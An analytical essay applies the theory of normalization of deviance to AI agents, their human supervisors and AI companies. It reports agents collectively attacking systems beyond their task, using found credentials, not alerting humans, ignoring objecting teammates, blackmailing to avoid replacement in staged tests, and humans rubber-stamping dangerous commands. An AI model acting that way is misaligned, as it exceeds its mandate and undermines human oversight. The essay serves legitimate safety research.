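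Agents also developed rules for shared work that let them place a "hold" on something, veto a plan or name an agent as its owner. When one owner stopped responding, another agent looked for a precedent and found a case in which an agent had waited and then acted. It announced a countdown, then did the same. The owner later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan and took their silence as consent.

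Some of these procedures weakened quickly. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages so that others could verify them. At least 19 agents published the means to check their signatures. But one agent accepted a signed message without checking it, then reported that it had acted on signed authority. Banja's nurses did something similar when they entered both passwords themselves, although their procedure took much longer to weaken.

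### Normalization or knowing violation?

Vaughan's normalization requires people to notice a danger signal and then come to regard it as acceptable. Many of the agents did notice, writing that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That agent was excusing something it still regarded as out of bounds, which resembles the moral disengagement of Welsh's participants more than the signed waivers at NASA.

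The rise from 20 to over 90 percent is weaker evidence of imitation than it looks, because the successful agent had also told the others that the method worked. An analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 sought information about how the test would be scored. Twenty-five mentioned an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An agent indifferent to its peers might still join after hearing of the success. In Han and colleagues' investment game, by contrast, the last agents to join had little to gain.

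Some agents may also have mistaken requests on the board for orders. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations. Experimenters could separate these influences by telling some agents only that a method works, and others only that many of their peers use it.

Peers could restrain an agent as well as encourage it, though restraint of any kind was rare. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. One agent declined to join the attack at all, and another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but otherwise continued.

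A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none of them followed through. One decided that reporting was not its task, and others saw no way to do it. Some took their concerns to the board instead. These agents apparently had no obvious channel for warning a human, unlike Boisjoly and his colleagues, who had one, though it failed.

The board's own rules are the closest thing here to normalization. One agent that had found login details for an outside cloud service reasoned that the board had placed no hold on them, so it was free to see what they gave access to. It no longer considered the original limits of the task, and judged its conduct by rules that other agents had made up a few days earlier. But the record as a whole looks more like knowing violation, encouraged by peers and by reports that it worked, because the investigators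 found many agents that still recognized the original limits. If most agents had reasoned as this one did, the group would have been following a new standard in good faith.

The transcripts could provide a better test. If agents were normalizing the activity, they should have remarked less often that it was out of scope the longer they spent on the board. If they were knowingly breaking the rules, the remarks should have continued at about the same rate, or stopped only because the agents had already settled the matter. To rule out that possibility, a researcher could ask an agent late in its run whether its original instructions allowed what it was doing.

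### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so many of the examples are paraphrases. The investigators say that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

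They also worried that a serious investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this worry affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings.

The way the investigators read the transcripts is the larger weakness for the question of norms. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators caught several errors and found that their reading agents often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. They did not have time to check the count of motives in detail. They looked more closely at only 10 to 30 transcripts for evidence that agents recognized the activity as out of scope, so they cannot tell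 what share of the 700 did.

The investigation also did not cover how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI disclosed in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. One board disappeared on July 6, when OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software that held it. By July 8, agents in the new test had started again.

This is a rough version of the test of remedies. If the habit had existed only in the old messages, erasing them should have ended it. Agents facing impossible tasks may have come up with the same idea again, or training may have made the idea more likely by changing the weights. Neither explanation requires agents to have passed the habit on in writing, though the mailboxes show that they did pass on smaller conventions that way once the new board existed.

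### Trust that grows while nothing goes wrong

Vaughan's theory applies directly to the people who supervise agents, since they can normalize deviance just as people in other organizations do. The security researcher Johann Rehberger made this argument in a 2025 essay, which Willison quotes at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Rehberger observes that language models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker has hidden other instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. Companies still let the models' output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing bad happens, so they become less careful or drop human review, and mistake the lack of a successful attack for security.

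Rehberger's passage contains no data on how many companies do this, but the reasoning is sound. Suppose someone has used an agent for 750 sessions without harm. Even if the risk of harm were 1 in 250 per session, this would still happen about 5 percent of the time (0.996⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The record is therefore fairly good evidence that the risk is no higher than 1 in 250, but at that rate the user should expect three harmful sessions in the next 750. The record is even weaker evidence about the risk from attackers, who may not have tried yet.

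Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how people with different amounts of experience, measured in completed sessions, used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asked for permission before each action, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a later experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and secretly replaced one routine request in each session with a plainly dangerous command.

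| Measure | Less experience | More experience |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
| Dangerous commands that testers blocked | About 17% (early in a session) | About 5% (after 50 requests) |

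"Experience" means months of work in the table's first two rows, which come from real use, but perhaps a few hours in the third, which comes from the experiment.

### Less supervision or a different kind?

Anthropic interprets the increase in interruptions as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but let it work and step in when something goes wrong instead of checking every action beforehand. This is plausible, since a manager who reads every email a new employee sends will usually stop after a few months, and that would not usually be considered deviance.

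Interruptions are a poor measure of vigilance. Users who turn off permission requests can intervene only by interrupting, so they will almost inevitably interrupt somewhat more. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures do not show how often users stopped or missed something dangerous.

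The comparison between new and experienced users is also weak because people who distrust the agent may stop using it long before their 750th session, leaving a group that was always more willing to approve everything. Anthropic could check this by following the same people from their first session to their 750th. The company also notes that some users may simply be changing a default setting they never liked.

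Some evidence suggests that users have good reason to trust the agent more. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A supervisor should intervene less when the agent makes fewer mistakes. But success at the task can hide other problems, as in Salle and colleagues' experiments, where agents scored about as well after summaries had dropped some of the agents' rules.

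Humans also supervise agents less on complex tasks. Among the actions Anthropic could observe from other companies' agents, humans were involved in 87 percent of those on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent of those on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Most of the observed actions seemed low-risk, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, though Anthropic relied on Claude to make these classifications.

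Users are also letting the agent work alone for longer. Most turns in Claude Code last less than a minute, but the longest 0.1 percent went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that something other than better models contributed, perhaps growing trust. The longest turns have since become somewhat shorter, possibly because the number of users doubled.

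### Habituation to permission requests

The experiment gives more direct evidence of a failure in supervision. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked the dangerous command. Testers were less likely to block it later in a session, but about 83 percent let it through even early on, so the decline doesn't explain most of the failure.

A tester who approves without reading never notices a danger signal, and so has not reinterpreted one. Such approval is closer to the ignored alarms that Sedlar and colleagues describe than to the O-ring decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue. Fatigue can make normalization easier, because people who stop looking at warnings will go longer without being alarmed.

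The testers also worked in isolated environments, where a disaster would not have harmed them, so they may have been less careful than people using their own files. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so some of the decline may reflect differences between testers unless Anthropic randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

Users approve 97 percent of permission requests in ordinary use, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of those, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* infers from this that people are better at judging plans than single commands,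 but people can also reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way.

The same article cites *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which analyzed more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. As people used the agents for longer, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22 percent fewer comments on individual lines. Reviewers may have become lax, or the code may have improved. Mixing some of the early code into later reviews without telling the reviewers would help to distinguish these explanations.

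About 62 percent of users have gone further and, at least once, turned the requests off or told the agent not to ask again about some kind of action. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests already off. Whether this counts as normalization of deviance depends on whose standard it breaks. A hobbyist who changes Anthropic's default setting breaks no rule. A programmer does break a rule if their employer requires a person to check every command, and the term fits if the whole team does the same and nobody objects.

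### AI companies and their own standards

Barkett and colleagues extend the argument from individual supervisors to the companies that build the models. In their account, a company treats good test results and an uneventful release as proof that both the model and the tests are sound. Each release without a catastrophe then helps justify the next one and makes stricter standards harder to argue for. Safety researchers may see a problem but have no authority over the release. Outside regulators often lack the expertise to check, because people acquire it mainly by building the systems.

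Barkett and colleagues' closest historical comparison is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. Software that pushed the plane's nose down had started as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing gradually gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees also did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. Barkett and colleagues see the same weakness in AI, where companies write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have complied.

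The comparison identifies a real conflict of interest, but does not show that any AI company has drifted. Its historical cases all ended in disaster, so, like the shuttle files, they offer no comparison with cases that did not. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. They think awareness is not enough while the pressures remain, but concede that this is hard to verify.

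Their most important admission is that the evidence is ambiguous. Safety researchers have left AI companies and complained publicly, and the companies have repeatedly revised their safety policies. Both facts fit normalization of deviance, but they also fit organizations that are learning and adapting under difficult conditions. In a new field, a company may have to revise a rule because it wrote it before anyone knew much about the risk.

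Barkett and colleagues would check whether revisions follow safety findings or competitors' moves, and would also look at the direction of the changes. They expect normalization to make the language more permissive over time, whereas learning would qualify or strengthen the thresholds. This seems too simple, since learning can also justify a looser rule. They also want to use the testimony of former employees, some of whom describe standards eroding over releases in which nothing visibly went wrong. These accounts are valuable, but people who leave in protest are likely to take a darker view than those who stay, so researchers would need to interview both.

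It can be hard to tell learning from normalization, as Anthropic's change to Claude Code in August 2026 shows. The company made "auto mode" the default for individual and team accounts, so a separate AI system checks the agent's actions instead of the user. In the experiment with testers, this system blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The change looks like learning because the evidence that people miss most of these commands is new safety information. But Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes, so it has a commercial reason to make the change too.

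Among sessions in real use that Anthropic's safety checks had flagged for further review, severe unintended harm was likely in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users choose the mode themselves and may prefer manual approval for risky work, so these data do not settle which mode is safer.

The checking system still let through 116 dangerous commands in the experiment, and people may come to trust it for the same reason they came to trust the agent. Anthropic could make its next revision easier to judge by first publishing the rate of missed commands at which it would restore manual approval or restrict what the agent may do.

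## Which mechanisms carry over and which depend on human institutions

People who supervise AI agents can normalize deviance just as people in other organizations do. For the agents themselves, each mechanism must be checked separately to see whether its parts, signs and remedies carry over. Researchers also disagree about whether organizations are a useful model for AI at all, and their arguments help show which parts of the theory can apply.

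### The dispute over organizations as models for AI

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares contracts with reward functions, the scoring rules that developers use to train some AI systems. Both leave gaps because nobody can foresee every case. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Similarly, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system went in circles collecting points without finishing the race. People fill the gaps in contracts with law and custom, but an AI system can do the same only if its developers build or train that ability into it.

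Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also point out that human agents have interests of their own, so a principal has to give them a reason to cooperate, while an AI system gets its goal from its designer. In principle, that goal is the same as the designer's. But if the stated reward differs from what the designer wants, the system will pursue the reward instead, and economists can analyze the result as a conflict of interest.

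*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies principal-agent theory to systems in which one AI agent delegates tasks to others. Each agent has its own limited context, so the agents doing the tasks have read material that the supervising agent has not. Rauba and colleagues argue that having the supervisor read everything would remove the reason for delegating, and that text does not fully reveal a model's internal computation. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, similarly observes that tight control over an agent can cancel the benefit of having one.

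Principal-agent theory also requires the agent and principal to have conflicting goals, so it fits drift in AI agents less well. An AI agent can break a rule because a summary of its context omits the rule, even when its goals don't conflict with its principal's. The theory helps explain why nobody notices the violation, but often not why it happens.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had warned that people could lose control of society as capable AI systems pursued goals that are easy to measure. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse*, the economist Robin Hanson used the same theory to argue against him. Hanson wrote that research on human agents has not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet they predict only modest losses. He suggested that a twelve-year-old monarch is not obviously worse off with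 more capable advisers.

Stuart Armstrong objected in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that this depends on institutions or rivals being able to stop agents from abusing their power. Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk* (2020), found only two economic models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Hanson answered that people can criticize any theory for its assumptions. That is true, but a model with this assumption cannot show that agents rarely take actions the principal didn't foresee. *Governing AI Agents* quotes a 2022 finding that more capable AI agents often exploit badly specified rewards, earning more reward while doing worse at what the designer wanted.

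Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls groups of agents a "partial organizational analogue". These groups divide work, hand it over and follow routines, as organizations do, but they lack careers, trust and professional identity. Prompts, memory and permissions hold them together instead. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) also argues for adapting organizational ideas to agents rather than copying them.

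The distinction is useful, but Liu's evidence for it is limited. Liu mainly relies on 8,000 simulated tasks, in which arrangements modelled on human committees and hierarchies did worse than a single agent. The efficiency score penalizes handing work over, so some of that result follows from the scoring. Liu also tested four arrangements with commercial models, but ran each only 12 times, which is too little data for a general conclusion. Average quality in those runs was 92 out of 100 for a single agent, 89 for a chain of specialists and 94 for agents with shared memory.

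### A verdict for each mechanism

The strength of evidence in the table refers to agents, not to the people who supervise them.

| Mechanism | Human cause | Counterpart in agents | Strength of evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging by precedent | Earlier waivers and habits | Past actions in context or stored memory | Strong for copying, weak for growth by small steps | Carries over |
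| Reading the absence of harm as safety | Lucky escapes and clean records | Saved results that record success but not risk | Suggestive | Probably carries over |
| Treating a measure as the goal | Appraisal by numbers or rules | Training rewards and test scores | Strong, but the habit often precedes the run | Carries over, often without drift |
| Using gaps in the mandate | Vague laws and the agency's own preferences | Unclear instructions and trained preferences | Moderate | Carries over |
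| Production pressure | Schedules, budgets and superiors | A trained drive to finish | Moderate | Carries over altered |
| Structural secrecy | Division of labour and layered reports | Summaries and handoffs | Strong for lost rules, mixed for teams | Carries over altered |
| Socialization | Teaching and pressure from colleagues | Copying other agents | Mixed | Carries over altered |
| Careers and budgets | Pay, promotion and funding | None during an ordinary run | Little direct evidence | Depends on institutions |
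| Staff turnover | People leave with what they know | Summaries, restarts and replacement models | Strong for forgetting | Depends on institutions, but substitutes exist |
| Organizational survival | Jobs and supporters to protect | Resistance to replacement in staged tests | Weak as a cause of drift | Depends on institutions; a substitute is possible |
| Rival principals | Legislators or member states disagree | Developers, operators and users disagree | Moderate | Carries over altered |
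| Legislative deadlock | Several bodies can block a correction | None if one person can change the instructions | None for agents | Depends on institutions |

### Precedent, luck, measures and gaps

Copying precedent passes all three tests. An agent's context or stored memory contains the precedent, and several agents that inherited a bad record continued it. Drift fell when researchers replaced the record with filler, and errors stopped spreading when researchers corrected saved solutions.

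The evidence so far shows that agents can repeat a bad precedent, but not that they usually turn a small departure into a larger one. In one experiment, violations still rose with the size of an agent's memory after researchers shuffled the order of past events, even though a moving baseline depends on that order. Most newer agents also stayed close to their assigned goal when they built their own records.

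An organization or agent can take the absence of harm as a sign of safety only if it learns how its actions turned out. NASA learned this every time a shuttle landed, but an agent's run often ends before its actions have consequences. A coding agent may finish in an hour and leave a security hole that causes trouble months later, so the absence of harm during its run is no evidence that its work was safe.

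An agent can see the outcomes of its earlier actions if they are stored in its memory. The refund simulation and the experiment in which agents learned to skip a useful tool both fit the mechanism, but neither gave agents a near miss and varied how the record described it. Barkett and colleagues add that an engineer can measure damage to an O-ring, whereas many failures of AI systems are harder to see. A record that shows no harm may therefore mean only that nobody could detect it.

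Trained systems often treat a measure as the goal, as the boat-racing example shows. Merton's officials learned to value rules for their own sake over years in an office, but a model can have the equivalent habit from its first action. A model that pursues a score in the same way throughout is misaligned but not drifting. An agent can start to drift if it saves its highest-scoring solutions or trains on them, because the measure then influences each new round of work. Better measures help both organizations and agents, provided that somebody notices what the old measure left out.

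An incomplete mandate also lets AI agents act on their own preferences, even though they have no department to enlarge. In the pollution example, the agency's preference for a stricter rule determined which way policy moved. Training can also give an agent a preference, such as favoring security over speed in the coding tests. Clearer instructions removed nearly all the drift in one trading test but made little difference to most agents in another.

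### Pressure, secrecy and imitation in altered form

NASA could have relieved production pressure by delaying a launch or asking Congress for more money. An agent's drive to finish comes largely from training, so a longer deadline may make no difference. The drive may also depend little on how important the task is. OpenAI's model, for example, got past restrictions just to post a benchmark result.

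Developers can reduce the pressure to finish a task by rewarding models for stopping when they cannot finish within the rules, and users can say that an unfinished task is acceptable. Fewer violations occurred in tests where an engaged user asked questions, which suggests that supervision can also help. Because the pressure is present from the start, it may produce one large violation instead of drift. It leads to drift only if something else, such as a saved precedent, makes each violation more likely than the last.

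Structural secrecy can occur in a single agent, without a hierarchy, because a summary can omit a rule and leave the agent unaware of it in later steps. Teams of agents add a form closer to the one in human organizations. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on ten business consulting tasks and two software tasks. They based the consulting tasks on conduct that US federal agencies had penalized, such as discriminatory lending. They scored the results for business success and ethics, mainly using criteria adapted from Anthropic's published document guiding its models' conduct.

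Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. Some single agents refused the consulting tasks, but refusals explained only about 22 percent of the ethics gap. Human raters, who did not rely on the automatic scores, gave single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1 and teams 0.38.

Judging by the transcripts, this may be partly because a manager agent divided the task, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethical limits on the whole project. When some agents raised concerns, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In a software team, one agent proposed a way to recommend as much misinformation as possible, because misinformation attracted more views. A second agent had written a more balanced program itself, but approved the plan when asked.

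These are recognizable signs of structural secrecy, but they are not inevitable. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 on the consulting tasks and nearly disappeared on a hospital task, but it stayed at 0.14 on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no comparable general gap in GPT models, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both arrangements. Their study shows how a rule disappears when work is divided, but it can't show how a team drifts because it didn't follow teams over time.

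Of these mechanisms, socialization differs most between people and AI agents. A new nurse may adopt a shortcut to win acceptance or avoid offending a senior colleague, whereas an agent may simply continue a pattern in its context. The survey *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes experiments where groups of agents developed shared conventions without a central authority. A small group that consistently used a different convention could make the other agents switch once it was large enough.

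A convention is not necessarily a norm, however. People drive on the same side of the road partly because they expect others to do so, and they disapprove of drivers who don't. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers must measure both kinds of expectation before they call shared behavior among agents a norm. As another check, *Reading the Room* (2026) places a new agent among others, some of which have odd habits that the group does not enforce, and counts how often the newcomer copies those habits. Copying them would show imitation but not the existence of a group norm.

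The agents on OpenAI's message board copied one another's procedures, but many still described the attack as outside their task. Imitation can therefore spread a practice among agents without making it seem legitimate to them, which weakens the parallel with normalization.

### Careers, survival and deadlock

An agent has no salary, mortgage or promotion to lose, so Barkett and colleagues' account of pressure on safety researchers applies to an AI company's staff but not directly to its agents. Carlier and Davidson suggest that economists could replace wages in their models with other resources an AI system might value, such as computing power. For now, training rewards are the closest substitute. They can make a model behave as if it had something to gain, but during an ordinary run the agent receives no reward for its next action.

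Limits on time, tokens or money are an AI agent's counterpart to a budget. They can create pressure within a run, and an agent close to a limit might skip a check, as a hurried worker would. But they do not give the agent an interest in a larger budget next year.

Staff turnover has closer analogues in AI agents. A summary of an agent's earlier work can omit the reason for a rule, and a replacement model may interpret the same instructions differently. An operator can prevent some of this loss by copying the original instructions exactly, which no organization can do with a retiring engineer's experience.

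The polio charity looked for a new mission because its staff and volunteers wanted it to continue. Most AI agents stop when their task ends, and the operator can start another copy. Rauba and colleagues cite tests in which models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked information when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. These staged conflicts do not show that ordinary agents gradually give up their assigned purpose to keep running. A system that ran continuously, controlled its own resources and learned from staying in operation would be a closer analogue to the charity.

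AI agents already have rival principals, since a developer's standing instructions may conflict with a user's request. Several models in the trading experiments followed the user. But this disagreement rarely protects an agent as it protected the agency in the pollution example, because an operator can change the instructions or stop the run without anyone else's consent. Deadlock could return if a company required its legal, sales and security departments to agree on every change to an agent's instructions. The agent might then keep operating under a bad rule because each department preferred a different replacement.

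### Copies, restarts, replays and speed

Organizations cannot duplicate an experienced employee, but operators can run thousands of copies of the same agent. This makes some errors worse. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 percent of bad orders. Three reviewers with independent errors would all miss the same order only 0.1 percent of the time (0.1³). Three identical agents that always make the same mistake would still miss 10 percent. If they share a mistake half of the time and err independently otherwise, the rate is

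0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 5 percent

Adding copies of the same AI agent as reviewers can make a review look independent when it mostly isn't. Liu recommends varying the models, tools and sources of evidence. Even that may not be enough if every reviewer sees the same misleading summary.

The analogy with human organizations is weaker where an operator can clear an agent's context and restart it from the original instructions, since NASA could not make its engineers forget earlier flights. Clearing the context also removes useful warnings, so the agent may repeat a mistake it had already discovered.

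Another advantage is that investigators can replay a run with part of its record removed. But even a complete log may not fully explain a run, because the model may act differently the second time and the log may omit its internal computation. Logs can also grow too long for people to read, and reviewers then depend on summaries, which can hide the same information again.

Speed makes drift more dangerous because it removes many of the chances to intervene that Vaughan saw in slow change. If an agent made one decision every ten minutes and each raised the accepted limit by 2 percent, the limit would double after 35 decisions, in less than six hours and before a supervisor returned the next morning. The same speed lets researchers observe many runs in a week, so an organization can find drift sooner if it looks for it before giving the agent real authority.

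### Six months of purchases

Suppose a company has an agent buy supplies for 26 weeks. Any order above $2,000, including delivery, needs the manager's approval, and total spending must stay below $30,000 a month. In the third week, a machine stops and the manager does not answer. The agent orders a $1,950 part without approval, and the $90 delivery charge brings the total to $2,040. The part arrives on time and nobody objects.

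An agent with full context can see both the rule and the breach. The trading experiments suggest that a newer agent would often return to the rule, but also that a bad record can influence later choices. If the agent starts to treat delivery as exempt, its next unapproved order may cost $2,100. It may also have set up a monthly order for the same part at $2,040. An agent could apply the rule correctly to new orders and still leave the monthly one in place, much as the trading agents kept their old stocks.

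Weekly summaries can change the instructions themselves. "Orders above $2,000 need approval" may become "avoid large orders", and the breach may become "urgent parts do not need approval". If each summary has a 5 percent chance of losing the rule and the agent cannot recover it, the rule has about a 28 percent chance of surviving 25 summaries (0.95²⁵). The real rate of loss may be higher or lower, but even a small risk accumulates when it recurs every week. Keeping the rule word for word removes this risk, but an exception could still lose its explanation.

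The clearest advantage of restarting an agent is that it limits how far small changes can accumulate. An agent restarted each Monday sees only its original instructions. If it raised a $2,000 spending limit by 2 percent five times a week, the limit would reach about $2,208 before the next restart. Without restarts, the same increases would take it above $26,000 in 26 weeks.

But an agent that remembers only one week cannot apply a monthly limit. It might spend $9,000 in each of four weeks, for a total of $36,000, without noticing that it had exceeded the limit. The company could give it a list of earlier orders, but the agent would then see the unapproved $2,040 purchase as a precedent again. A better solution is to have ordinary software calculate the month's total and give the agent only that number.

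A restart also cannot correct a misreading that comes from the model. If the agent thinks it is allowed to split a $3,600 purchase into two orders of $1,800, it may do so every week, which would be a repeated violation but not drift. *Of Models and Tin-Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023), cited in a reply to Hanson's post, found that agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' objectives in a simple online shopping task. Those models are old, but the result is a reason to check how an agent behaves at the start before blaming its history.

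| Arrangement | Main danger | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | An earlier breach becomes a precedent | Compare every order and recurring purchase with the $2,000 limit |
| Weekly summaries | The rule or the reason for an exception disappears | Compare each summary with the original instructions |
| Fresh start each week | The agent loses the monthly total or repeats a misreading | Add up orders across weeks and look for split purchases |

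The trading and summary experiments were shorter and used other tasks, so these are predictions, not results. The company could test them by giving the same requests to 20 copies of the agent in each arrangement, including one for $2,300 in the last week. If copies with full records asked for approval less often than copies with a fresh start, their history would be the likely cause. Removing only the $2,040 order from some records would show whether that precedent mattered.

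### Remedies that transfer

Comparing current conduct with the original standard should carry over well to AI agents. For the purchasing agent, ordinary software can block any order above $2,000 that lacks approval, even if many earlier ones went through. A standard such as "treat customers fairly" is harder to check because the reviewer has to interpret it, and the reviewer's idea of fairness may also shift over time. Judging some early cases again would help reveal such a shift.

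Sunset clauses can also work for exceptions. The manager could approve unsigned orders for one machine until Friday, after which the software would restore the usual rule. The note in the agent's memory should include the expiry date and the reason. Extending the exception would then require a new decision, whereas an exception stored in ordinary memory continues until somebody removes it.

The kind of independent review the Columbia board wanted transfers less easily to AI agents. A second agent has no career at stake, but it may share the first agent's training, context and mistakes. Shen and colleagues found that simply adding reviews did not close the ethics gap in their teams. A reviewer needs the original rule, direct evidence of what the agent did and the power to stop it. Using a different model for the review may also help.

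Barkett and colleagues recommend that organizations record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the production chain. The same procedure could address a problem in Shen and colleagues' teams, where agents stopped emailing teammates that objected. Software could send each objection to a person and withhold the final product until that person replied. Agents have less need for anonymous reporting because they have no jobs to protect, but it still matters for the employees who supervise them. Agents mainly need a working channel and instructions that permit them to use it.

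Barkett and colleagues also want evidence of safety before a company moves a system to the next stage of deployment. An operator could apply this to an agent's permissions by requiring specific tests before raising the agent's purchasing limit to $5,000. Six months without a complaint would not be enough, especially if nobody had checked for split orders.

Dismissal, promotion and pay do not carry over directly to AI agents. Rauba and colleagues suggest adapting reputation systems and competitions between agents, which might influence a model during training or help an operator choose between models. But telling an agent with fixed weights that it will receive a bonus only adds text to its context. Replacing it with an identical copy that reads the same record changes even less. Vaughan's warning about replacing people applies even more strongly here, because the new agent has the same weights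 as well as the same position.

Menon and colleagues warn that an agent that resists drift by holding firmly to its goal may be harder to correct if the goal is wrong. Operators therefore need agents that follow the current instructions, and a reliable record of who changed those instructions and why.
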